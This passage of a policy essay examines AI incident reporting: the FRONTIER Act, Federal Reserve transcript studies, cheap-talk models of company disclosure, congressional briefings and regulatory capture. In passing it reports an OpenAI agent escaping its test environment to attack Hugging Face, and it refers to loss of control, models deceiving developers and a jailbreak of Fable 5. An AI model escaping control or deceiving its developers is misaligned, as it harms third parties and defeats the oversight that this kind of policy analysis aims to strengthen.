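None of the three laws requires the company to tell the shipping firm, although the firm has the most urgent need to know. Other laws may fill part of this gap. European data protection rules, for instance, normally require the firm itself to tell a regulator within 72 hours that someone has taken personal data. To do that well, it needs to know who broke in and what they copied.

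### The FRONTIER Act

A federal bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would cover the Rotterdam attack more clearly. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, led the work on it, and Obernolte introduced it in the House on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Under the bill, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident even if it harms nobody. The same is true of stolen weights and of a model that deceives its developer, as *Congress moves at tech pace* points out. The company would have 72 hours to report the incident to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

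But the bill does not define "loss of control". A company could argue that an agent told to hack was following instructions and had merely picked the wrong target. The Under Secretary could perhaps settle this through guidance or regulations.

The bill would also penalise delay more heavily. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, but every day counts as a new violation, so a company that reported a month late could owe about $30 million.

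Large developers would send quarterly summaries of risk from internal use, as in California, and pay for a yearly audit. The bill defines large developers as companies with more than $50 million in revenue that have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. This definition would include a research company that spends heavily but sells little, which California's revenue test could miss. The Under Secretary could raise these thresholds but not lower them, so Congress would have to change the law if cheaper training methods let a smaller company build a dangerous model.

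Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending would also need continuing review by a government-licensed independent organisation. The reviewers would see unredacted records and report at least every six months. The review would cover internal use, so they could examine the test environments where the July attack began. They would have 72 hours to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the commerce secretary.

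The secretary could then suspend the model. *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, describes the limits on this power. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a fresh finding. The secretary would have to give reasons for each order and state what the company must do to end it. The company could demand a quick hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Anthropic had few of these protections in June, when the Commerce Department stopped two of its models by letter without explaining why. The bill would make its procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk, but an official who gave a different reason, such as export control, might still be able to avoid it.

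Another clause covers restricted releases like that of Mythos Preview. Developers must normally publish a report on a new model's risks by the time they release it. If they release it under confidentiality for security reasons, they can delay publishing the report but must send it to the Under Secretary at once. The clause would have given the Commerce Department a written account of Mythos in April, regardless of what Anthropic chose to say in its briefings. It might not have helped CISA, because the bill limits access to the reports on incidents and internal risks to people with a specific need to know, and does not list CISA as a recipient of any of them.

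Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who supports the bill, called the OpenAI escape "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors", according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. But under the bill, companies would report such incidents in confidence. Starting in 2028, Congress and the president would get a yearly summary without company names. The public would learn more from the audits, because companies would have to publish redacted versions.

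The bill would block state rules on the same subjects, and its sponsors name SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law as targets. State attorneys general could still sign up to receive the federal reports and sue companies that broke the federal rules. They could also enforce general laws, such as those against breaking into computers.

In early September the FRONTIER Act was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). That month Gold and Wu found little agreement in Congress on what to pass (*AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, 2026). OpenAI was the strongest supporter of separate talks in the Senate, while Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups feared the talks would let the industry police itself. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

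### Companies' objections

The state incident reports cost little to write. Companies spend more on monitoring their agents and on lawyers who decide whether an event qualifies, but they need the monitoring anyway to keep their agents from attacking other people's computers. Audits cost more, so the FRONTIER Act requires them only of companies that have spent at least $1 billion on AI. Such a company might still find a permanent team of auditors expensive if it earns $60 million a year.

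Companies also complain about conflicting rules. According to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), OpenAI proposed in June to copy the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law and then override the states. OpenAI called this plan "reverse federalism". CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* also treats the state laws as a possible model for a national law that would reduce the burden on companies.

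California and New York require the same four items in an incident report, so a company could send one document to both states within 72 hours. New York's office can also accept compliance with federal reporting rules instead of its own, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The European rules are harder to reconcile with the American laws because they use different categories of harm and require much more detail. A federal law would not remove those differences, and it could leave the public worse off if Congress overrode the state laws and then failed to fund the new regulator.

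The objection that reports could leak is stronger. A government office that collects accounts of AI companies' worst failures would be an obvious target for foreign spies. Exempting the reports from public-records law keeps them from journalists but not from hackers. Companies can reduce the danger by leaving out details an attacker could use, since an official can judge how serious a flaw is without a working exploit. California's law also requires officials to consider trade secrets and security before they pass a report to another agency.

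Other developers can't learn from reports that stay within government, though. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt et al., 2024) proposed that companies share safety-critical information with the rest of the industry and civil society as well as with governments. The July attack supports this proposal. Anthropic checked its own tests for similar break-ins because OpenAI had disclosed the attack publicly. Anthropic would have had no reason to check if OpenAI had only filed a confidential report with California.

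## Does secrecy leave officials better informed?

The argument for both confidential reports and closed-door briefings is that companies will admit more to officials if the public isn't listening. Outsiders have no transcripts of the AI briefings, so they can't test this directly. The best evidence comes from the US Federal Reserve, where policymakers spoke for years believing that no full record of their words would survive.

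### The Federal Reserve's transcripts

The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) sets American interest rates. Staff taped its meetings to help them write the minutes, and members thought the tapes were then erased. In October 1993, while Congress was pressing the Fed, most members learned that typed transcripts had survived in the archives. The Fed soon agreed to publish them with a five-year delay. *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) quotes the Fed's chairman, Alan Greenspan, who told Congress that year that he feared publication would produce "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

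Researchers could therefore compare what members said before and after they knew outsiders would read it. Meade and Stasavage did this first, in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (2008). Greenspan usually proposed an interest rate and then asked the other members for their views, so Meade and Stasavage recorded who disagreed aloud at meetings from 1989 to 1997. After 1993 members were less likely to voice disagreement, even allowing for the state of the economy. Their votes, which the Fed had published all along, did not change. This suggests that publicity changed what members were willing to say, not what they thought of Greenspan's proposals.

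The effect was moderate. *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making* (Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello, 2026) covers 347 meetings between 1970 and 2008. Before the change, 29% of recommendations from the governors, who work in Washington, differed from the chair's. That share fell by about ten percentage points after the change. Among the presidents of the regional banks, the rate of disagreement fell by about four points.

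Members of the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee disagreed in private more often than their official votes showed. Meade (2005), in *The FOMC*, found that 11.8% of voting members disagreed aloud with Chairman Greenspan's proposed rate, but only 7.5% of official votes were dissents. Members without a vote disagreed more often, 19.3% of the time.

Hansen and colleagues then asked whether publication also had benefits. They used software to analyse what the 19 people who were members in October 1993 said, again covering 1989 to 1997. Publicity should matter most to members who still have a reputation to build, so the researchers also compared newcomers with colleagues who had about 20 more years in the Federal Reserve system. This comparison helps separate the effect of publication from the effect of changes in the economy, which affected all members.

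| In the discussion of what to do about interest rates | Average change after 1993 | Newcomers' change relative to veterans |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers mentioned | +45% | +78% |
| Questions asked | −29% | −52% |
| Separate statements | −16% | −34% |

Members spoke more from prepared texts and argued less with one another. Newcomers became about 3.5% more likely, relative to veterans, to go along with Greenspan. That last result is fragile, since Hansen and colleagues found no significant difference when they used the earlier study's record of who had dissented.

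The earlier part of each meeting, in which members described the economy, improved. Members used 53% more numbers, and newcomers raised a wider range of subjects, probably because they had prepared more carefully. Other members became more likely to take up the subjects newcomers raised. By one measure, newcomers' influence on what Greenspan discussed at the next meeting rose by 12% relative to veterans', and by two other measures it rose less. Hansen and colleagues conclude that the gain from preparation probably outweighed the loss from conformity, but they don't claim that interest-rate decisions improved.

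Gardner and Woolley (2017), in *Enhancing the Fed's transparency didn't hurt its deliberations*, doubt that publication did much harm. They counted words associated with reasoning in every transcript from 1978 to 2007. The share of sentences containing such words was 14.3% before the change and 18.6% after it, but most of the rise began when Greenspan became chairman in 1987. After they accounted for who was chairman, publication had no significant effect. They also point out that disagreement with Greenspan was already low, and that several moderates joined the committee during the years Meade and Stasavage studied. But counting such words can't show whether members held back their boldest objections, so both findings may be right.

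Iaryczower and colleagues estimated how often members recommended the right policy. In their model, publication made recommendations better in recessions and worse in booms, but improved them overall. The improvement came mainly from members suppressing their policy biases to look competent and impartial. The estimate depends on many assumptions about what members knew and wanted, but it points to a benefit of publicity that Greenspan left out of his warning.

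The Fed's experience gives some support to the case for privacy, mostly because people asked more questions when they expected no audience. They also seem to have prepared less. This evidence concerns publication after five years, which is a much milder form of publicity than a televised hearing.

### Executives are not committee members

FOMC members receive the same staff forecasts and share the job of setting a sensible interest rate. They may worry about their careers, but none of them is there on behalf of a company. An AI executive knows things nobody else at the meeting knows and works for a company whose income depends on how officials react.

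A closed briefing keeps out journalists, competitors and customers, but the executive still faces the officials who could restrict the product. After the Commerce Department shut down two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, an executive with an embarrassing fault to report had at least as much reason to fear those officials as the press.

The results apply better to the officials themselves. Senator Mike Rounds argued in 2023 that his colleagues would be more comfortable asking about AI in private, and the fall in questions at the Fed, especially from newcomers, suggests he was right. Most members of Congress are new to AI. But privacy doesn't help them if the format stops them from asking questions, as it did at that year's forum.

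Hansen and colleagues describe a compromise at the Bank of England. Its interest-rate committee debates freely on one day and reads prepared statements on another, and the bank publishes transcripts of only the second day, after eight years. Similarly, officials could publish the company's prepared presentation from an AI briefing once any flaws are fixed, and keep the questions private.

Companies sometimes volunteer bad news in private. In the summer of 2026, they reportedly warned the NSA that their models were making progress on mathematics useful for breaking encryption. They could not have announced this safely, and they needed the government's help to prepare for it. Sam Altman had much less to gain from discussing that July's attack on Hugging Face, and he spent little time on it with senators. Both conversations were private, so what the companies wanted from officials probably explains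 the difference.

### What officials can learn from talk alone

A frank speaker can still be wrong, as Anthropic's executives might have been about Mythos 5 before the British tests. A speaker can also sound frank while slightly distorting the truth, and economists have studied how much a listener can learn in that case.

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses a well-informed sender who talks to a receiver with somewhat different aims. The receiver can't check the message and knows the sender is biased. The paper shows that the sender can credibly reveal only a range in which the truth lies, and that the ranges generally get narrower as the two sides' interests get closer.

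As a hypothetical example, suppose a problem's severity is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 (harmless) to 1 (disastrous). Officials want a response equal to the severity. The company wants a response that is lower by an amount b, perhaps because restrictions would delay its product. Each side's loss is the square of the gap between the response it wants and the one officials choose.

If b were 0.1 and officials believed exact figures, the company would report a severity of 0.6 as 0.5. Officials who expected this would add 0.1 to every report, so the company would subtract more, and officials would soon learn nothing from exact figures. The company can still choose credibly between two vague messages, "mild" and "serious", as long as it never gains by picking the wrong one.

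Call the boundary between them t. Officials who hear "mild" know only that the severity is between 0 and t, so they choose the midpoint, t/2. When they hear "serious" they choose (1 + t)/2. A company whose problem is exactly at the boundary must like both responses equally, so the response it wants, t − 0.1, has to be halfway between them:

t − 0.1 = (1 + 2t)/4, so t = 0.7

The company therefore calls 70% of problems mild. Officials choose a response of 0.35 to these and 0.85 to the others. Their expected squared error is about 0.031, compared with 0.083 if they had heard nothing and always chosen 0.5. The company's claims thus help officials even though nobody can check them, but officials who hear "mild" about a problem of 0.65 will give it only about half the response it needs.

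| Gap between the two sides' aims (b) | Most messages the company can credibly use | Where the messages divide | Officials' expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any number | The company can report the exact figure | 0 |
| 0.05 | Three | 0.53 and 0.87 | 0.016 |
| 0.1 | Two | 0.7 | 0.031 |
| 0.25 or more | One, which tells officials nothing | Nowhere | 0.083 |

In *Cheap Talk*, Dean (2017) derives the general rule for this case, which puts the boundary between two messages at 0.5 + 2b. The boundary reaches 1 when b is 0.25. At that value or higher, the company would call everything mild, and officials should ignore it. These figures are the best case. Officials who distrust the company completely may ignore everything it says even when b is small, and the company then has no reason to choose its words carefully.

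Officials learn more from an admission than from reassurance, because "serious" narrows the severity to a range of 0.3, while "mild" leaves a range of 0.7. A company might instead want to exaggerate, for example because frightened officials might buy its product. If it wants a response 0.1 too high, the boundary moves to 0.3 and it calls 70% of problems serious, so officials learn more from its reassurances than from its warnings.

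Real officials may not know whether a company is inclined to exaggerate a risk or play it down. In April 2026 some people accused Anthropic of "fear tactics" over Mythos Preview, implying that it had exaggerated the danger. Two months later the company wanted officials to believe that a jailbreak of Fable 5 was minor. Good evidence supported both accounts, but an official who had heard only from the company would have had to guess how much to correct each one, and in which direction.

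Secrecy can help in this model if it brings the two sides' interests closer. Suppose a company understates its problems mainly because a public admission would hurt its share price. Its b might be 0.25 in public and 0.1 in private, and officials would then learn something only in private. But if the company mostly fears regulation, b is the same in both settings. Privacy also lets a company tell investors that its model is extraordinarily powerful and tell officials that it is nothing to worry about. This would be harder if both audiences could read both statements.

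Officials can sometimes learn more by asking two parties. In an example from *Lecture 4* (Wolitzky, 2024), two senders both know the truth, and the receiver threatens to respond to any disagreement with an action that both would hate, so neither gains by lying alone. House committee staff met Anthropic and OpenAI separately in April 2026, but each company knew its own model far better than its rival's, so a difference between their accounts would not have shown that either was false. The method suits an incident such as the July attack better, because OpenAI and Hugging Face each had their own records of it.

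### Evidence that officials can check

Companies can also show officials evidence. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* distinguishes Sobel and Crawford's approach from that of two 1981 papers by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom. Grossman and Milgrom assumed that a speaker can withhold information but cannot lie about it, as when a company decides whether to show a genuine test result.

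Suppose every company has run the same test, which gives a danger score from 1 to 5, and each wants officials to think its model is safe. A company with a 1 will disclose its score. Officials then know that any silent company scored between 2 and 5, or 3.5 on average if all scores are equally common. A company with a 2 will not want officials to assume 3.5, so it discloses its score too. The same reasoning applies to a 3 and then a 4. Only companies with a 5 have nothing to gain by disclosing, so officials can treat silence as a 5.

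Officials would learn everything without forcing anyone to disclose. In the earlier example, they remained badly informed even when the company wanted a response only slightly lower than they did. But the argument requires officials to know that the evidence exists, and they often don't. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* analyses listeners who are unsure what a speaker knows. It uses the example of the former US attorney general Alberto Gonzales, who may have feigned ignorance and whose motives were still unclear some ten years later.

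If only half the companies have run the test and officials can't tell which, a company may now be silent because it has no score to report. Officials who hear nothing from a company should assume a score of about 3.4, the average across untested companies, which average 3, and tested ones hiding a 4 or a 5. A company with a 4 or a 5 is therefore better off silent, so officials don't hear about the most dangerous models.

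A weakness of California's SB 53 is that a developer's quarterly summary covers only the assessments the developer has chosen to do. If the law required particular tests, developers could no longer say they had nothing to report because they had not run them. A government test would also remove that excuse, because officials would then have the result themselves.

Silence is also hard to interpret when a company has a good reason for it. An unpatched flaw or a trade secret justifies withholding some details, but a company with something to hide can give the same reason. Officials would need someone they trust to examine the material and confirm that the reason is real.

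A company can also select evidence without faking any of it. If it runs 20 tests and shows the three best, officials need to know about the other 17. This was part of the problem with the OpenAI preview that Oren Cass criticised, since the audience saw one successful task and did not know how many others had failed.

Secrecy makes it easier for a company to be selective about the results it shows, because it keeps out people who would notice what is missing. A rival's engineer or an independent tester might ask why the company had shown a model's score with its safeguards on but not with them off, while a senator's assistant might not know that the second score existed. An agency can avoid this by sending the company a list of expected results before the meeting, so that officials can see if the company declines to provide one.

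### Informed but unable to act

Officials who do get accurate information may be unable to use it. Under American law, for example, a president who authorises a covert action must normally report it to the intelligence committees of both houses of Congress. In extraordinary circumstances the president can limit the report to eight people: the party leaders in each house, and the senior Republican and Democrat on each intelligence committee. They generally can't discuss what they hear with colleagues or staff.

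In July 2003 the Bush administration briefed a similarly small group about a secret programme of surveillance without warrants. On the day of the briefing, Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote by hand to Vice President Dick Cheney. He said that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer, could not consult staff or counsel, and felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse these activities". He kept a sealed copy of the letter, which he released in December 2005 after the New York Times revealed the programme.

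President Bush defended the programme partly by saying that his administration had briefed congressional leaders more than a dozen times. The briefings gave Rockefeller some responsibility for the programme but little control over it. Pat Roberts, his Republican counterpart, accused him of feigning helplessness, since a senator has many ways to put pressure on the executive branch. Rockefeller could have protested more in private, as Roberts said, but he could not hold a hearing, ask an expert whether the programme worked or explain to other senators why they should change the law.

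It is unclear whether staff could attend the NSA's 2026 briefing on Mythos for the leaders of the same committee. Staff are even more important for AI than for most intelligence topics, because few senators would know to ask whether a monitoring tool reads a model's reasoning or only its actions. The House Homeland Security Committee's staff did attend classified briefings that April, but could not share the details with outside experts.

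Under a 2010 law, a president who limits which lawmakers receive a covert-action report must give written reasons, send the other intelligence committee members a general description and reconsider the limit within 180 days. No such rule applies when a company or agency briefs a few lawmakers about a frontier model. A similar rule could be useful, because the need for secrecy often ends when someone fixes a flaw or releases the model.

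### Capture and expertise

Critics of private access also worry about regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it supervises. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Even without bribery, officials who hear about AI mainly from three companies may start to share those companies' view of which risks are serious and which rules are practical. Smaller competitors and critics don't hear what the companies say in closed briefings, so they can't correct it.

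The August 2026 review framework is the clearest reason for concern, because the three companies most likely to face a review commented on a secret draft. Consulting them was reasonable, but officials could also have asked independent testers and smaller developers. Without the drafts, outsiders cannot tell whether the companies improved or weakened the rules.

Other events that year fit less well with the theory that companies capture the officials they brief. In June, the government restricted Anthropic's and OpenAI's models even though both companies had briefed officials extensively.

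Private access to officials can, however, help one company against another. Amazon's chief executive reportedly raised the Fable 5 jailbreak with the White House. The problem was real, and Amazon, as an investor in Anthropic, had reasons not to exaggerate it. But without written evidence from officials, Anthropic could not fully answer the case against it. A less scrupulous company could use the same access to delay a competitor.

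The usual reply to critics is that officials need the companies' expertise, and for some kinds of knowledge they do. For example, only Anthropic could tell UK AISI how it had trained Mythos 5. An agency that refused private meetings to stay independent would understand a model's failures less well.

A government can hire general expertise. UK AISI's staff can design a cyber test, read an agent's records and recognise a weak explanation, so they depend on a company mainly for facts about its own model. Officials without such colleagues also need the company to interpret those facts, which gives the company far more influence over their decisions.
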